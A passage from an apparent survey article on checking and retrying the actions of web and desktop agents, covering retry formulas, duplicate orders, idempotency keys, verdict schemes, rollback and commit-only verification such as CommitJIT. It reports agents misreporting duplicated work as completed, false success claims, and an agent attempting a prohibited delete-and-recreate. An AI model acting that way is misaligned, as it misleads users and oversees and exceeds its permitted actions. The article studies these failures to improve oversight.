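|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Check, one attempt | 76% | 4% | 20% |
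| Check, up to two attempts | 91.2% | 4.8% | 4% |
| Check, up to three attempts | 94.2% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

The check removes most of the silent errors on the first attempt. Retries then correct most of the unresolved steps, but silent errors rise from 4% to 5%.

More attempts would add very little. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for language models that generate several answers and submit one that a verifier accepted. As n grows, the share of correct results approaches ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), which is the precision of the verifier's approvals. In this example, that precision is 0.76 / 0.80, or 95%, however many times the agent tries.

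A more lenient verifier lowers that ceiling. If f were 50%, about the rate that Andrade and colleagues found for some models judging whole runs, the ceiling would be 88%. A harder step lowers it more. With the original verifier and an agent that succeeded on only 30% of attempts, three attempts would leave 54% of steps correct, 27% wrong but accepted, and 19% unresolved.

### When the second attempt repeats the first mistake

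The formula assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, which is usually too optimistic. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% across 128 problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The model's success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

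*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) therefore calculates separate rejection rates for easy and hard tasks. We can do the same for the agent's steps. Suppose four out of five steps are easy and the agent gets them right 95% of the time, and the rest are hard and it gets them right only 20% of the time. Its first attempts still succeed 80% of the time overall. But 65% of the steps the verifier rejects are hard, so second attempts succeed only 46% of the time.

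In the worst case, the agent always gets four steps out of five right and always gets the fifth wrong. After up to three attempts, the results are:

| | Correct | Silently wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps equally hard | 94.2% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Some steps easy, some hard | 86.9% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Agent always right or always wrong | 80.0% | 9.8% | 10.2% |

In the last row, the retries correct no mistakes. They only let the verifier accept good steps it had wrongly rejected, and give it two more chances to accept the bad ones. Silent errors rise from 4% after one attempt to almost 10% after three.

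The verifier can also repeat its mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. If the agent produced the same page each time and the verifier always judged it the same way, retrying would not change the result.

Agents that operate screens often get stuck like this. Zhang and colleagues, in *Don't Act Blindly*, cite a study of 1,265 runs in which 72.3% of failures were timeouts caused by repeating an action that didn't work. They tested phone agents by showing them an unchanged screen and a history that listed the last action as carried out. One agent, UI-TARS-7B, repeated the failed action in only 13.4% of cases but found the right recovery in just 45.5%. Their own model of the same size, which they trained to recognise failed actions, did so in 52.5%.

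A good fallback action, like those ReUseIt learns, raises the formula's p on the second attempt, while an unguided retry may leave it close to zero.

### Repeating an action that worked

The formula also assumes that a rejected attempt does no harm. This is true of idempotent actions, which have the same effect whether the agent does them once or several times. Choosing "2" from a list of passenger numbers is idempotent, but pressing a plus button or placing an order is not.

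With the figures above, 4% of first attempts succeed but set off a false alarm (0.8 × 0.05). If the action is placing an order, the agent then tries to order again. Over three attempts, about 4.2% of runs end with two or more orders, and the formula counts nearly all of them as correct. The verifier accepts the result and exactly one order is placed in 90.3% of runs, compared with the 94.2% given by the formula.

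Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy called verify-before-retry. When an action has an unclear result, such as a timeout, code around the agent's tools looks up the stored record before doing anything else. The answer can be:

- **True.** The record shows the intended result, so the code reports success and doesn't repeat the action.
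- **False.** The result is missing, so the code repeats the action.
- **Unknown.** The evidence is inconclusive, so the code waits and looks again if it has attempts left.

This is a read-back, and it has to cover the whole result, because a check only that an invoice exists would pass an invoice with the wrong amount.

The experiment used simulated tools that the agent called directly, without web pages or screenshots. An agent built on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite had two jobs: activating a customer's account, which included sending exactly one welcome message, and recording an invoice. The researchers added four kinds of fault at random. A timeout could hide an action that had gone through, a change could take time to become visible, an action could be only partly completed, or an action could conflict with someone else's change. At the highest fault level, the probabilities were 35%, 25%,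 15% and 10%, respectively.

They compared verify-before-retry with an agent that repeated the action immediately. Both could retry once, and each figure comes from 25 runs:

| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Success, verify-before-retry | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, verify-before-retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
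| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Looking before retrying prevented most of the duplicate actions. Success rates can hide these duplicates. In the invoice results, at the highest fault level, the agent that retried blindly reached the right final state in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%.

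A separate test on the customer task included a third version, which looked up the record but never retried. If it couldn't confirm the result, it reported a failure.

| Medium faults, customer task | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry only | 58% | 42% |
| Verify only | 80% | 20% |
| Verify-before-retry | 72% | 28% |

Most of the benefit came from the checks themselves, and the retry may even have done more harm than good. But the paper doesn't state how many runs this test had, and the eight-point difference could be chance. The method may also be flawed, because the published algorithm, taken literally with a limit of one retry, repeats the action and then returns "failure" without checking the result. An agent that received "failure" might well send a second welcome message.

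### When the first request is still on its way

A record can also be missing because the service has not finished processing the request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with LIMBO, six simulated services that include billing, email and social media. Nine models completed tasks while the services injected faults, and a hidden ledger recorded every charge, email and post.

The six strongest models checked before trying again, so they almost never duplicated a request that had gone through but whose reply was lost (0.5% of episodes). When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because they found no sign of it and sent it again before the original arrived.

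Li proves that without a limit on how long a request may take, checking alone can't ensure that an agent repeats lost requests but not delayed ones. A lost request and a delayed one look the same to the agent until the delayed one goes through. Any agent that would eventually repeat the lost request will therefore also repeat the delayed one if the delay is long enough.

Waiting works if the delay is short and known. When requests took 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before looking got exactly one result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour produced exactly one result in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes. The models' own attempts at waiting were even less successful. All 123 episodes in which an agent waited at least a minute and then repeated a delayed request ended in a duplicate, mostly because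 the agent allowed for the lag in displaying new records but not for the delay in creating them.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a rule for retries. If a lookup returns "not found", the action may have failed for good, may still be running, or may have worked without showing up yet. Repeating the action creates a duplicate in the last two cases. A retry is therefore justified only with proof that the first attempt had no effect and never will, or with a valid idempotency key, which is a label sent with a request so that the service recognises a repeat and doesn't carry it out again.

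Idempotency keys work well where services accept them. In Li's experiments with four models, when the first request was still in progress, allowing a key on every request reduced duplicates from 61% to 9%. Reusing the original key never produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

An agent clicking through an ordinary website usually can't add a key, so it depends on the site to recognise a second submission. It can look for the order in the order history, but an empty list doesn't prove that pressing "Pay" again is safe. A screenshot of the payment page proves even less, since the agent may see the same spinning icon in all three cases.

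The code around an agent can cause duplicates too. Li found that a common kind of automatic retry, which repeats failed requests before the model receives the error, cut the share of episodes with exactly one result from 72% to 50%. When an agent had duplicated something, it reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so users may not find out.

### Verdicts finer than yes and no

A yes/no check gives the same "no" for a page that is still loading, a click that missed and a site that has logged the user out. But the agent should wait in the first case, click again in the second and log in again in the third.

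*EchoPath* has its verifier choose one of four verdicts instead. They could apply to the passenger step on a flight form like this:

- **Succeeded.** The field shows two adults and no children, so the agent goes on.
- **Progressed.** The passenger menu has opened but the numbers haven't changed yet. The agent should continue from the open menu, because clicking the field again might close it.
- **Pending.** The page is still updating and nothing is clearly wrong, so the agent should wait and look again.
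- **Blocked.** An error message covers the form, or the screen hasn't changed at all. The agent needs to remove the obstacle or find another way.

The published prompt defines the verdicts but not how to respond to them, so this section uses the obvious response to each. It can be hard to tell "pending" from "blocked" in a single screenshot because a slow page and a frozen one may look alike. A time limit is a simple way to decide between them.

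EchoPath is mainly a way to record a successful desktop procedure and replay it later with new text. If a replay fails because a button has moved or a dialog is in the way, a model finds the button or closes the dialog, and the replay continues. If it fails because the wrong program is open or a required document is missing, the agent abandons the recording and makes a new plan.

With three models, EchoPath successfully replayed 87.3% to 92.8% of its recorded tasks. With GPT-5.5, the median task used about 20,000 tokens, compared with 586,000 for an agent that received the earlier run only as written guidance. The median time fell from 316 seconds to 128. These reductions come from replaying recorded actions. The researchers didn't compare the four verdicts with a plain yes or no, so we can't tell whether the finer verdicts helped.

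Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Coati*, do specify a response for each verdict. Coati is an agent that runs as an app on an Android phone. After an action, a small model compares the screens before and after with the result the agent expected:

| Verdict | What the verifier found | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The expected change happened | Continues |
| Failed | The action had no effect, or the expected result is missing | Makes a new plan, knowing that the action failed |
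| Drifted | The agent has ended up somewhere that doesn't fit the task | Recovers from there or stops |
| Unexpected | The screen changed, but not as predicted | Continues reasoning from the new screen |
| Unknown | There isn't enough evidence | Looks again without assuming success |

The answer "unexpected" is useful because an agent sometimes takes the right action but predicts the wrong result. If a site skips the passenger menu and opens a full-page form, the agent can fill in the form. With a strict yes/no check, it would go back and try to open a menu that doesn't exist.

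A separate check examines the agent's claim that the whole task is finished. Ying and colleagues tested both kinds of check together on 116 phone tasks. The share of the agent's success claims that were false was 8.0% without the checks (9 of 112) and 5.4% with them (16 of 299 over three trials), but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. The success rate was 89.7% in the one trial without the checks and averaged 86.5% in the three trials with them, though the first of those three also reached 89.7%.

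The evidence from rejected claims is more encouraging. Over the three trials, the final check rejected 61 of the agent's claims of success. The agent went on to solve 40 of those tasks and report failure on the other 21. We don't know how many of the 40 were already complete when the check rejected them.

More verdicts don't help if the screen lacks the evidence. In two trials, Coati tapped the camera's shutter button and nothing happened, but the check accepted the task because a viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. In another run, the agent correctly added or changed six items in a list, but the check rejected its work three times because no single screen showed all six. Coati now records the items it has handled in a repeated action, so the check can use both the record and the screen.

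### Waiting, repeating or taking another route

If the page may still be changing, waiting is the best first response, because it can't create a duplicate. The wait should end when something specific happens. Vardanyan's agent has a command that pauses until given text, such as "Loading" or a success message, appears or disappears. The agent also needs a time limit in case the text never changes, after which it should treat the step as failed.

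Repeating an action makes sense only if it is safe to repeat and there is a reason to expect a different result. A click on a button that wasn't ready meets both conditions if the button opens a menu. If the button submits an order, the agent should check whether the order already exists before clicking again.

Vardanyan gives the model a stricter instruction, "Never retry the same action twice". After a failure, the model must work out why it happened and try a fundamentally different approach, such as another control or a different sequence of steps. If that also fails, it must reconsider the goal. This rule would prevent some useful second clicks on slow pages, but the agent can avoid needing many of them by waiting before the first click.

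*VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes a system that enforces similar rules outside the model, which may be safer because Han's agent read notes about its failed actions and repeated them anyway. The system responds at three levels:

1. If the same action on the same target repeatedly changes nothing, the agent must use another kind of interaction, such as a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut.
2. If the same screen comes up three times without progress, the agent must change its overall strategy, for example by editing a file with code instead of through menus.
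3. A separate model reviews the recent steps and can call for a change of strategy when the problem is less obvious.

When the system calls for a switch, it bans the repeated action on the next step. On the flight form, an agent that keeps clicking an unresponsive plus button would have to type the number or use the keyboard instead.

### Going back several steps

Trying another route from the current page won't help if the mistake happened earlier. *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to any earlier point in its run. After each action, a model decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it picks an earlier step, and the browser reloads the address recorded for that step.

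On one set of tasks on live websites, an agent with rollback succeeded more often than one that could only go back one page at a time or start again. The success rate rose from 38.1% to 44.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, and from 49.6% to 51.9% with Qwen2.5 72B. The agent without rollback got stuck and needed to recover in 19% of runs, compared with 7% for the agent with rollback. GPT-4o scored the runs, so the success rates may include scoring errors.

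Going back too readily also wastes steps. A rival method scored every page and always moved to the most promising one. It switched pages more often and completed fewer tasks, partly because a page on the right path can look unpromising until the agent is close to the goal.

Reloading an earlier address restores the page, but a half-filled form may come back empty. Reloading also can't recall an email or cancel a payment. The researchers suggest that agents be more cautious before such actions and record more about the state of the page. Coati does something like this before pressing buttons such as "Submit", when it prompts a model once to check whether the screen shows every value the task requires. In one test, this check stopped an order for two copies when the user wanted three, and the agent corrected the number before submitting.

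### When to stop trying

Every agent needs a limit on attempts, but a badly designed limit can itself cause failures. In an early test of Coati, 14 of 32 failed runs stopped too soon, with steps still available. Coati now counts only consecutive failures of the same action on the same target and the same screen. A successful action resets the count, while waiting and taking a screenshot leave it unchanged. An agent can therefore continue after failing once on each of five fields, but not after failing five times on the same field.

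We can also use the retry formula to decide when another attempt is worth the risk. Let B be the benefit of a correct step compared with stopping, and C the harm of a silent error compared with stopping. If we ignore the cost of time and duplicates, the agent should try again only if:

psB > (1 − p)fC

With the original figures, ps is 19 times as large as (1 − p)f. An attempt is therefore worthwhile unless a silent error does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct step does good. But p falls after each rejection, because most of the remaining steps are hard. In the example with easy and hard steps, the ratio drops to about 4 for the second attempt and 1.6 for the third. A third attempt may still be sensible for a search filter, where a mistake does little harm, but for a payment the agent should stop much sooner and ask a person.

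Agents don't always ask when they should. In Li's experiment, they could ask a simulated operator who knew whether an action had gone through. When a service offered no way to look up the result, the strongest models asked the operator after 87% of faults that hid a completed or delayed action, and they created duplicates in 13% of such cases. When they could look up the result immediately, they usually relied on the lookup instead of asking, and the duplicate rate was 28%.

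Telling a model that outcomes will be checked can lead to more duplicate requests. With one of Li's safeguards, the model was told that the safeguard would verify the outcome before repeating any request. When a request was still in progress, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The safeguard did look up the record, but like the model, it couldn't detect the unfinished request.

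## CommitJIT and the case for checking only actions that change records

An agent can usually recover from clicking the wrong menu, but submitting the wrong form changes somebody's records. Abrich therefore argues that checks belong mainly at commit actions, such as submitting a form, saving a record or sending a message. In office work, a task typically takes 15 to 60 actions, and only one to three are commits. Abrich's system, CommitJIT, wraps around an existing agent, lets it navigate without visual checks, and concentrates its checks on commits.

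Abrich, the paper's only author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services based on it.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a verifier checks each of T actions, all of which worked, and wrongly objects to any one of them with probability e. If its errors are independent, then:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − e)^T

With e = 0.05, this is 72.3% for 25 actions, but about 10% if the verifier checks only two commits. Abrich adds that skipping the other 23 actions loses nothing, because navigation doesn't change stored records and any error in the records must have passed through a commit.

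The 72.3% is the chance of a false alarm during the run, and it is the chance of losing a good run only if the agent stops at the first alarm. If the verifier gets a second look and its second answer doesn't depend on its first, both answers are wrong with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. The chance of losing a 25-action run then falls to 6%. An agent with three retries, like ReUseIt's, would almost never lose a run this way, but it would have 1.25 false alarms per run on average, and each would use up a retry.

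The verifier's errors at different steps may also not be independent. If they come from something that stays the same throughout a run, such as a dark colour scheme, most good runs will have either no false alarms or a great many. In the extreme case, 5% of good runs have a false alarm at every step and the others have none. The chance of a false alarm in a run is then 5% however long the run is, but a second look doesn't help the runs that have them.

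Abrich's own data include an example of this. CommitJIT's visual verifier at first rejected 66 of 67 good screens from an unfamiliar health-record program. Checking only the commits would not have solved that problem, because the first commit would almost certainly have set off a false alarm.

### What an interruption costs

An interruption can disrupt an agent's work even when the agent can undo the action and retry. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether an agent was about to fail. When the critic predicted failure, their system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

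The critic was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen failure as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen success, and guessing would give 0.5. But on a question-answering test, undoing actions lowered the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%.

Let p be the agent's failure rate without interruptions, r the share of failures that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successes that they ruin. Then:

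Change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interruptions help only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that an interruption rescues and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interruptions would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time. On the full set of tasks, warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

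These agents didn't operate screens, so the percentages may not apply to web agents. But they are a better reason than the 72.3% to raise few alarms, because interruptions can do harm even when no single alarm ends the run. This harm is most likely when the agent usually succeeds.

### What one screenshot leaves out

Abrich's other argument is about what the verifier can see. Imagine 100 runs that end on the same "Saved" page, and in 10 of them the record is missing. If nothing on the page differs, a verifier has to treat the failed runs like the good ones. If it accepts 90% of the pages, it will accept nine of the failures on average. Where S is what the screen shows:

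P(accept and failed | S) = P(accept | S) × P(failed | S)

If failures are possible, the only way to bring the left side to zero is to accept nothing.

The proof is short because it assumes that the missing fact leaves no trace on the screen. Often there is a trace, such as a confirmation number or an error message, and a verifier that reads it can do better than the formula allows. The proof applies only when the screen shows no such clue, as with a record saved just before a crash.

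### Around a single commit

Suppose an agent has filled in a request for an insurer to approve a treatment and is about to press "Submit". CommitJIT handles the commit in this order:

1. Code checks that the names, dates and amounts on the form come from documents the agent was given. It also applies any written policies, such as a requirement for consent. If the request breaks a rule, the system stops and asks a person.
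2. The system writes "pending" in a log on disk and lets the agent submit. After a crash, it can look up the pending request instead of submitting it again.
3. It reads back the result and compares it with the expected values.
4. If the values differ, the agent receives a list of the differences and can attempt up to two repairs.
5. If the record still doesn't match, or the evidence remains unclear, a person takes over.

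The read-back has several levels because websites differ in what they allow. The simplest checks the screen after saving to see whether it shows the entered values, a confirmation number or an error message. A stronger one reopens the record or visits another tab. CommitJIT can also open a separate read-only session, or query the database if it has access. It stores the weakest level it used with the result, so later readers know how good the evidence was.

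This matters because the simplest level would probably accept the forged successes that Yin and colleagues planted, where the page reported a save that never happened. Comparing values also takes care, because a simple search for "$500" will match "$5000".

A read-back can raise false alarms if it checks the wrong place. In an early test with 24 runs of hospital office tasks, CommitJIT reloaded only one tab. It handed eight runs to a person, but five of those were correct and involved several tabs. A version that kept track of facts across tabs handed over three runs, one of which was correct.

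Finding an error after a commit doesn't mean the agent can repair it. In a small experiment in *EnvOS* (2026), the agent reread a value that the test program had altered, and it noticed the change every time. It recovered in all seven runs where it could still change its choice, but in none of the three where it had already submitted the form. In those three, the agent tried to delete and recreate the record, which the rules prohibited, when it could have reported the problem instead. CommitJIT's two repair attempts therefore need limits on what the agent may do, especially if the repair is another commit.

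Some commits are also easier to reverse than others. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes by how well the system can recover from them, and its default is to ask a person before any action in the three least recoverable classes. It warns that a recoverable action can still do harm, because people may read a public message before the agent deletes it.

### Calibration and the option to abstain

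When the page's structure doesn't show whether a save worked, as in many desktop programs, CommitJIT uses a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that returns "pass", "veto" or "abstain". If pixels are the only evidence, the system labels the result "visual only" and doesn't certify it as verified.

The 66 false alarms on the health-record program came from this model. An unfamiliar design had shifted its scores so far that almost every screen looked wrong. Abrich's remedy is to score the first few screens of each session, while the agent is only navigating, and calculate their average μ and standard deviation σ. The system then judges later screens by how unusual they are for that session:

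z = (score − μ) / σ

With three opening screens and an alarm only when z was above 2, the verifier raised no false alarms on the remaining 64 good screens. This method needs no correct answers to learn from. But having no false alarms doesn't show how many real errors the adjusted verifier would catch.

If a read-back later reveals the right answer, CommitJIT can use it to adjust the verifier. The method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a running value α, and a lower α makes the system more cautious. With a target error rate of 5%, the update in Abrich's test was:

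New α = α + 0.15 × (0.05 − error)

Here "error" is 1 after a mistake and 0 after a correct answer. A mistake lowers α by 0.1425 and a correct answer raises it by 0.0075, so it takes 19 correct answers to offset one mistake. One version of this method raised four false alarms on 59 good screens, and the method caught all five faults that Abrich planted. Its drawback is that it needs read-backs, which reduce the need for a visual verifier.

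### Two rates that belong together

Abrich measures results with two rates, both as shares of all tasks:

- The silent error rate is the share in which the system reports success but the task is incomplete or the agent broke a policy.
- The verified completion rate is the share in which the system reports success and the task is complete and within policy.

For task i, let A be 1 if the system reports success, C be 1 if the task is complete, and P be 1 if the agent broke a policy. Otherwise each is 0. With M tasks:

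Silent error rate = (1/M) × Σ A(1 − C(1 − P))

Verified completion rate = (1/M) × Σ AC(1 − P)

The two rates add up to the share of tasks the system reports as successful. In the remaining tasks, it asks for help or does not finish.

### Every step or only the commits

Abrich compared step-by-step checks with commit-only checks on live web tasks only once, using eight tasks in the administration pages of an online shop. Without checks, the agent reported success on all eight tasks and was wrong each time. It made three silent errors (37.5%) with a critic at every step and one (12.5%) with checks only at commits. The step-by-step checks used 59 model calls, compared with 11 for the commit-only checks.

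The saving in calls is clear, but the difference in silent errors is only two tasks and could easily be due to chance. The published p-values don't settle this, because they compare each kind of check with having none. Because no version of the agent completed any of the tasks, every objection was correct, and the test could not reveal false alarms, which are the main argument against step checks.

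A larger test used 120 recorded desktop runs by Claude Opus 4.5, of which 63 had succeeded and 57 had failed silently:

| When the verifier looked | Failed runs it stopped (of 57) | Good runs it stopped (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 57 | 63 |
| At commits | 20 | 24 |
| At commits, with scores adjusted to the session | 15 | 11 |

The 63 vetoed runs do show that false alarms accumulate, as Abrich says, but the step checks also stopped every failed run, so an alarm gave no information about whether a run was good. At commits, the unadjusted verifier stopped 35% of the failed runs and 38% of the good ones, which is no better than stopping runs at random. Its AUROC on single screenshots was 0.523. Using a poor verifier less often reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't make each alarm more reliable.

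Abrich got a larger improvement by training another version of the verifier to compare the first and last screens of a run, using 440 runs in six desktop programs. On 160 runs in four programs left out of training, AUROC rose from 0.627 to 0.791. The biggest gain was in the image editor GIMP, where AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.909, presumably because a finished edit is hard to recognise without the original picture.

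The second screenshot may not account for the whole gain, because the earlier verifier was trained on artificial web forms and the new one on desktop programs. With scores adjusted to each session, the new verifier stopped 6.9% of good runs and caught 52.1% of failures. Abrich attributes the missed failures to files, mail folders and settings that weren't visible in the screenshots.

### Fewer errors or fewer claims

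The next test covered 44 tasks in the online shop, GitLab and the customer management program SuiteCRM. Commit checks reduced silent errors from 95.5% to 50.0%. Adding policy checks and the option to ask a person reduced them to 27.3%. All 29 tasks that this version handed over needed help, but subtracting those and the silent errors from the total leaves only three tasks that it correctly reported as complete.

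For hospital office work, Abrich used tasks from *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 135 tasks in a simulated health-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax system. A task counts as complete only if every part is right, and the best agent in the original study completed 36.3% of the tasks.

Abrich ran 26 of these tasks with each of two models, for a total of 52 runs. CommitJIT reduced silent errors from 32 runs (61.5%) to one (1.9%), but verified completions also fell, from 20 runs (38.5%) to six (11.5%). The system handed the other 45 runs to a person, although the agent had completed 17 of them correctly.

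The value of this trade-off depends on how long a person needs to check each case. Abrich estimates seconds, which may be right for approving one prepared form. Comparing an authorisation request with records in several tabs would probably take longer, and an office that has to do this for 45 of 52 tasks hasn't automated much of its work.

Silent errors can fall because the system's reports of success become more reliable, or simply because it makes fewer of them. We can separate these effects by counting the wrong reports among all reports of success:

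| Test | Wrong success reports without CommitJIT | Wrong success reports with CommitJIT |
|---|---|---|
| 44 web tasks, commit checks only | 42 of 44 | 22 of 25 |
| 44 web tasks, with policy checks as well | 42 of 44 | 12 of 15 |
| 52 health-administration runs | 32 of 52 | 1 of 7 |
| 50 insurance appeals, after ten demonstrations | 31 of 50 | 1 of 11 |
| All 135 health-administration tasks, no clinic rules | 44 of 53 | 24 of 29 |

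In the 52 runs and the appeals, reports of success became much more reliable, though seven and eleven reports are too few for a precise estimate. On the full benchmark, 83% of the success reports were wrong with and without CommitJIT. The silent error rate still fell, from 32.6% to 17.8%, because the system reported success less often. Abrich acknowledges that a generic wrapper can't infer clinic rules that nobody has given it.

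For the appeals, CommitJIT learned rules from ten demonstrations. It paused on 39 of the 50 tasks, and verified completions fell from 38% to 20%. When it could ask a person for one missing detail, completions recovered to 32%, but silent errors rose from 2% to 10%. Abrich simulated the person's answers, so we don't know how well a busy clerk would answer.

Coverage doesn't always fall. On 16 tasks in business-management software, verified completions rose from 11 to 13 and silent errors fell from five to none. On 12 medical tasks, however, CommitJIT eliminated all 11 silent errors by handing over all 12 tasks.

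CommitJIT also has trouble with screens that arrive as compressed video. In 105 runs over a remote-desktop connection, it saved nothing to the wrong record but stopped 40 runs unnecessarily. Shifts of one or two pixels caused some of these stops, and a text cursor or image that hadn't settled caused others.

### The duplicate records that disappeared

In the first version of the paper, from November 2026, Abrich simulated crashes by stopping the agent's program partway through a batch of records and restarting it without its memory. Without CommitJIT, the agent created duplicate records in 68.8% of runs with one model and 62.5% with a newer one, but it created none with CommitJIT's log. Abrich concluded that better models would not solve this problem.

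The December revision withdrew that conclusion because the comparison had been unfair. The agent without CommitJIT had received only the page's buttons, links and fields, without the rest of its text, so it couldn't read that the first record was already there. When Abrich repeated the test and gave every version the page text, none created a duplicate in 32 runs. The log still reduced model calls from 280 to 100.

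This fits Li's finding that strong models almost never duplicate a finished request when they can look it up. Even with no duplicates in 32 runs, the true duplicate rate could be as high as about 9%. The new test also didn't include requests that were still in progress, which caused most of the problems in Li's experiment.

An earlier test with expired logins and lost replies had the same flaw, and Abrich has not rerun the test. In it, the agent created duplicates in 9 of 48 runs without CommitJIT and in none with it. Those figures don't measure how much the log would help an agent that can read the page.

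### Knowing which click is the commit

A system that checks only commits must recognise them beforehand, and a button's label may not be enough. *MobileGrail* (2026) gives two examples from Dropbox. Tapping "Delete link" only opens a confirmation dialog, but tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file immediately. A system that waits for a confirmation step in both cases will run its check after the file has been shared.

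*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could predict the consequences of an action. People labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Leading models at the time chose the right label for less than 60% of the actions. Training a small model on the data raised its accuracy from 37% to 80%, but it still missed about a quarter of the high-risk actions. Today's models may do better, but a commit-only system doesn't check an action if it fails to recognise that the action changes records.

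The check also has to cover everything that led up to the commit. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests in which agents on a final review page had to answer "SUBMIT" or "STOP" before continuing. The question reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points overall. The reduction was 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the review page, but the question made almost no difference when the agent had read the warning sign several steps earlier, in an email. A check at the commit may therefore lack the necessary evidence, even though Abrich is right that every wrong record passes through a commit.

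Many useful web tasks contain no commit. A flight search changes no booking, so a system that checks only commits would not stop an agent that mistakenly adds a child to a search for two adults and then reports the wrong fares. Most of ReUseIt's tasks were searches of this kind, where errors appear in the answer the user receives.

### StructAgent checks at milestones

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places its main checks between those two extremes. At the start of a task, a model writes a short list of milestones, which are results that later work depends on. On the flight form, "two adults and no children" would be a milestone because the search depends on it, but opening the passenger menu would not.

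The verifier checks the relevant milestones when the agent returns from a subtask and again when the agent claims to have finished. Only the verifier can mark a milestone as complete. If a flight search had five milestones, the formula would put the chance of at least one false alarm at 23%, compared with 72.3% for checking 25 separate actions. After a false alarm, the milestone stays pending and the run continues, with the agent making a new plan or trying again.

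StructAgent also compares screenshots before and after each turn, but this check can't mark a milestone as complete. It can report that the subtask is complete, should continue, has gone off track or is stuck, or that the turn had no effect. The answer only determines whether the agent carries on or returns to the planner, so a wrong answer does limited damage. The agent still gets quick feedback about a missed click.

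When a screenshot can't prove a fact, the milestone verifier can request one read-only test, such as searching a saved file, reading spreadsheet cells or comparing the page's address. A clear result overrides what the verifier concluded from the screen. In one task, the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no such file and kept the milestone open. The agent then recovered the image and finished the task.

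Wu and colleagues compared this verifier with a screenshot-only verifier on the final decisions in 354 desktop runs. The tests raised recall from 0.67 to 0.81, so the verifier rejected fewer successful runs. The published scores imply that precision stayed about the same, at roughly 73% for screenshots alone and 72% with the extra evidence. The new verifier therefore also accepted more failed runs, which made up more than a quarter of all the runs it accepted.

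The researchers then examined 100 earlier decisions on which the two verifiers disagreed. The verifier with extra evidence was right in 63, the screenshot verifier was right in 31, and 6 were unclear. The screenshot verifier did better when a test returned old information or matched something only loosely related to the goal.

Qwen3.5-27B completed 62.2% of the desktop tasks with StructAgent, compared with 31.6% on its own. StructAgent also added a planner, a memory of earlier tasks and direct tools for editing documents, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the checks.

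Wu and colleagues reviewed 83 of the remaining failures and attributed 30% of them to the verifier. Mistakes about the state of the task were the most common type. The verifier sometimes accepted weak evidence or missed that a later action had undone a completed milestone. On the flight form, the passenger count could pass its check and then reset when the agent changed the dates. A final check of the whole form just before payment would catch the reset.
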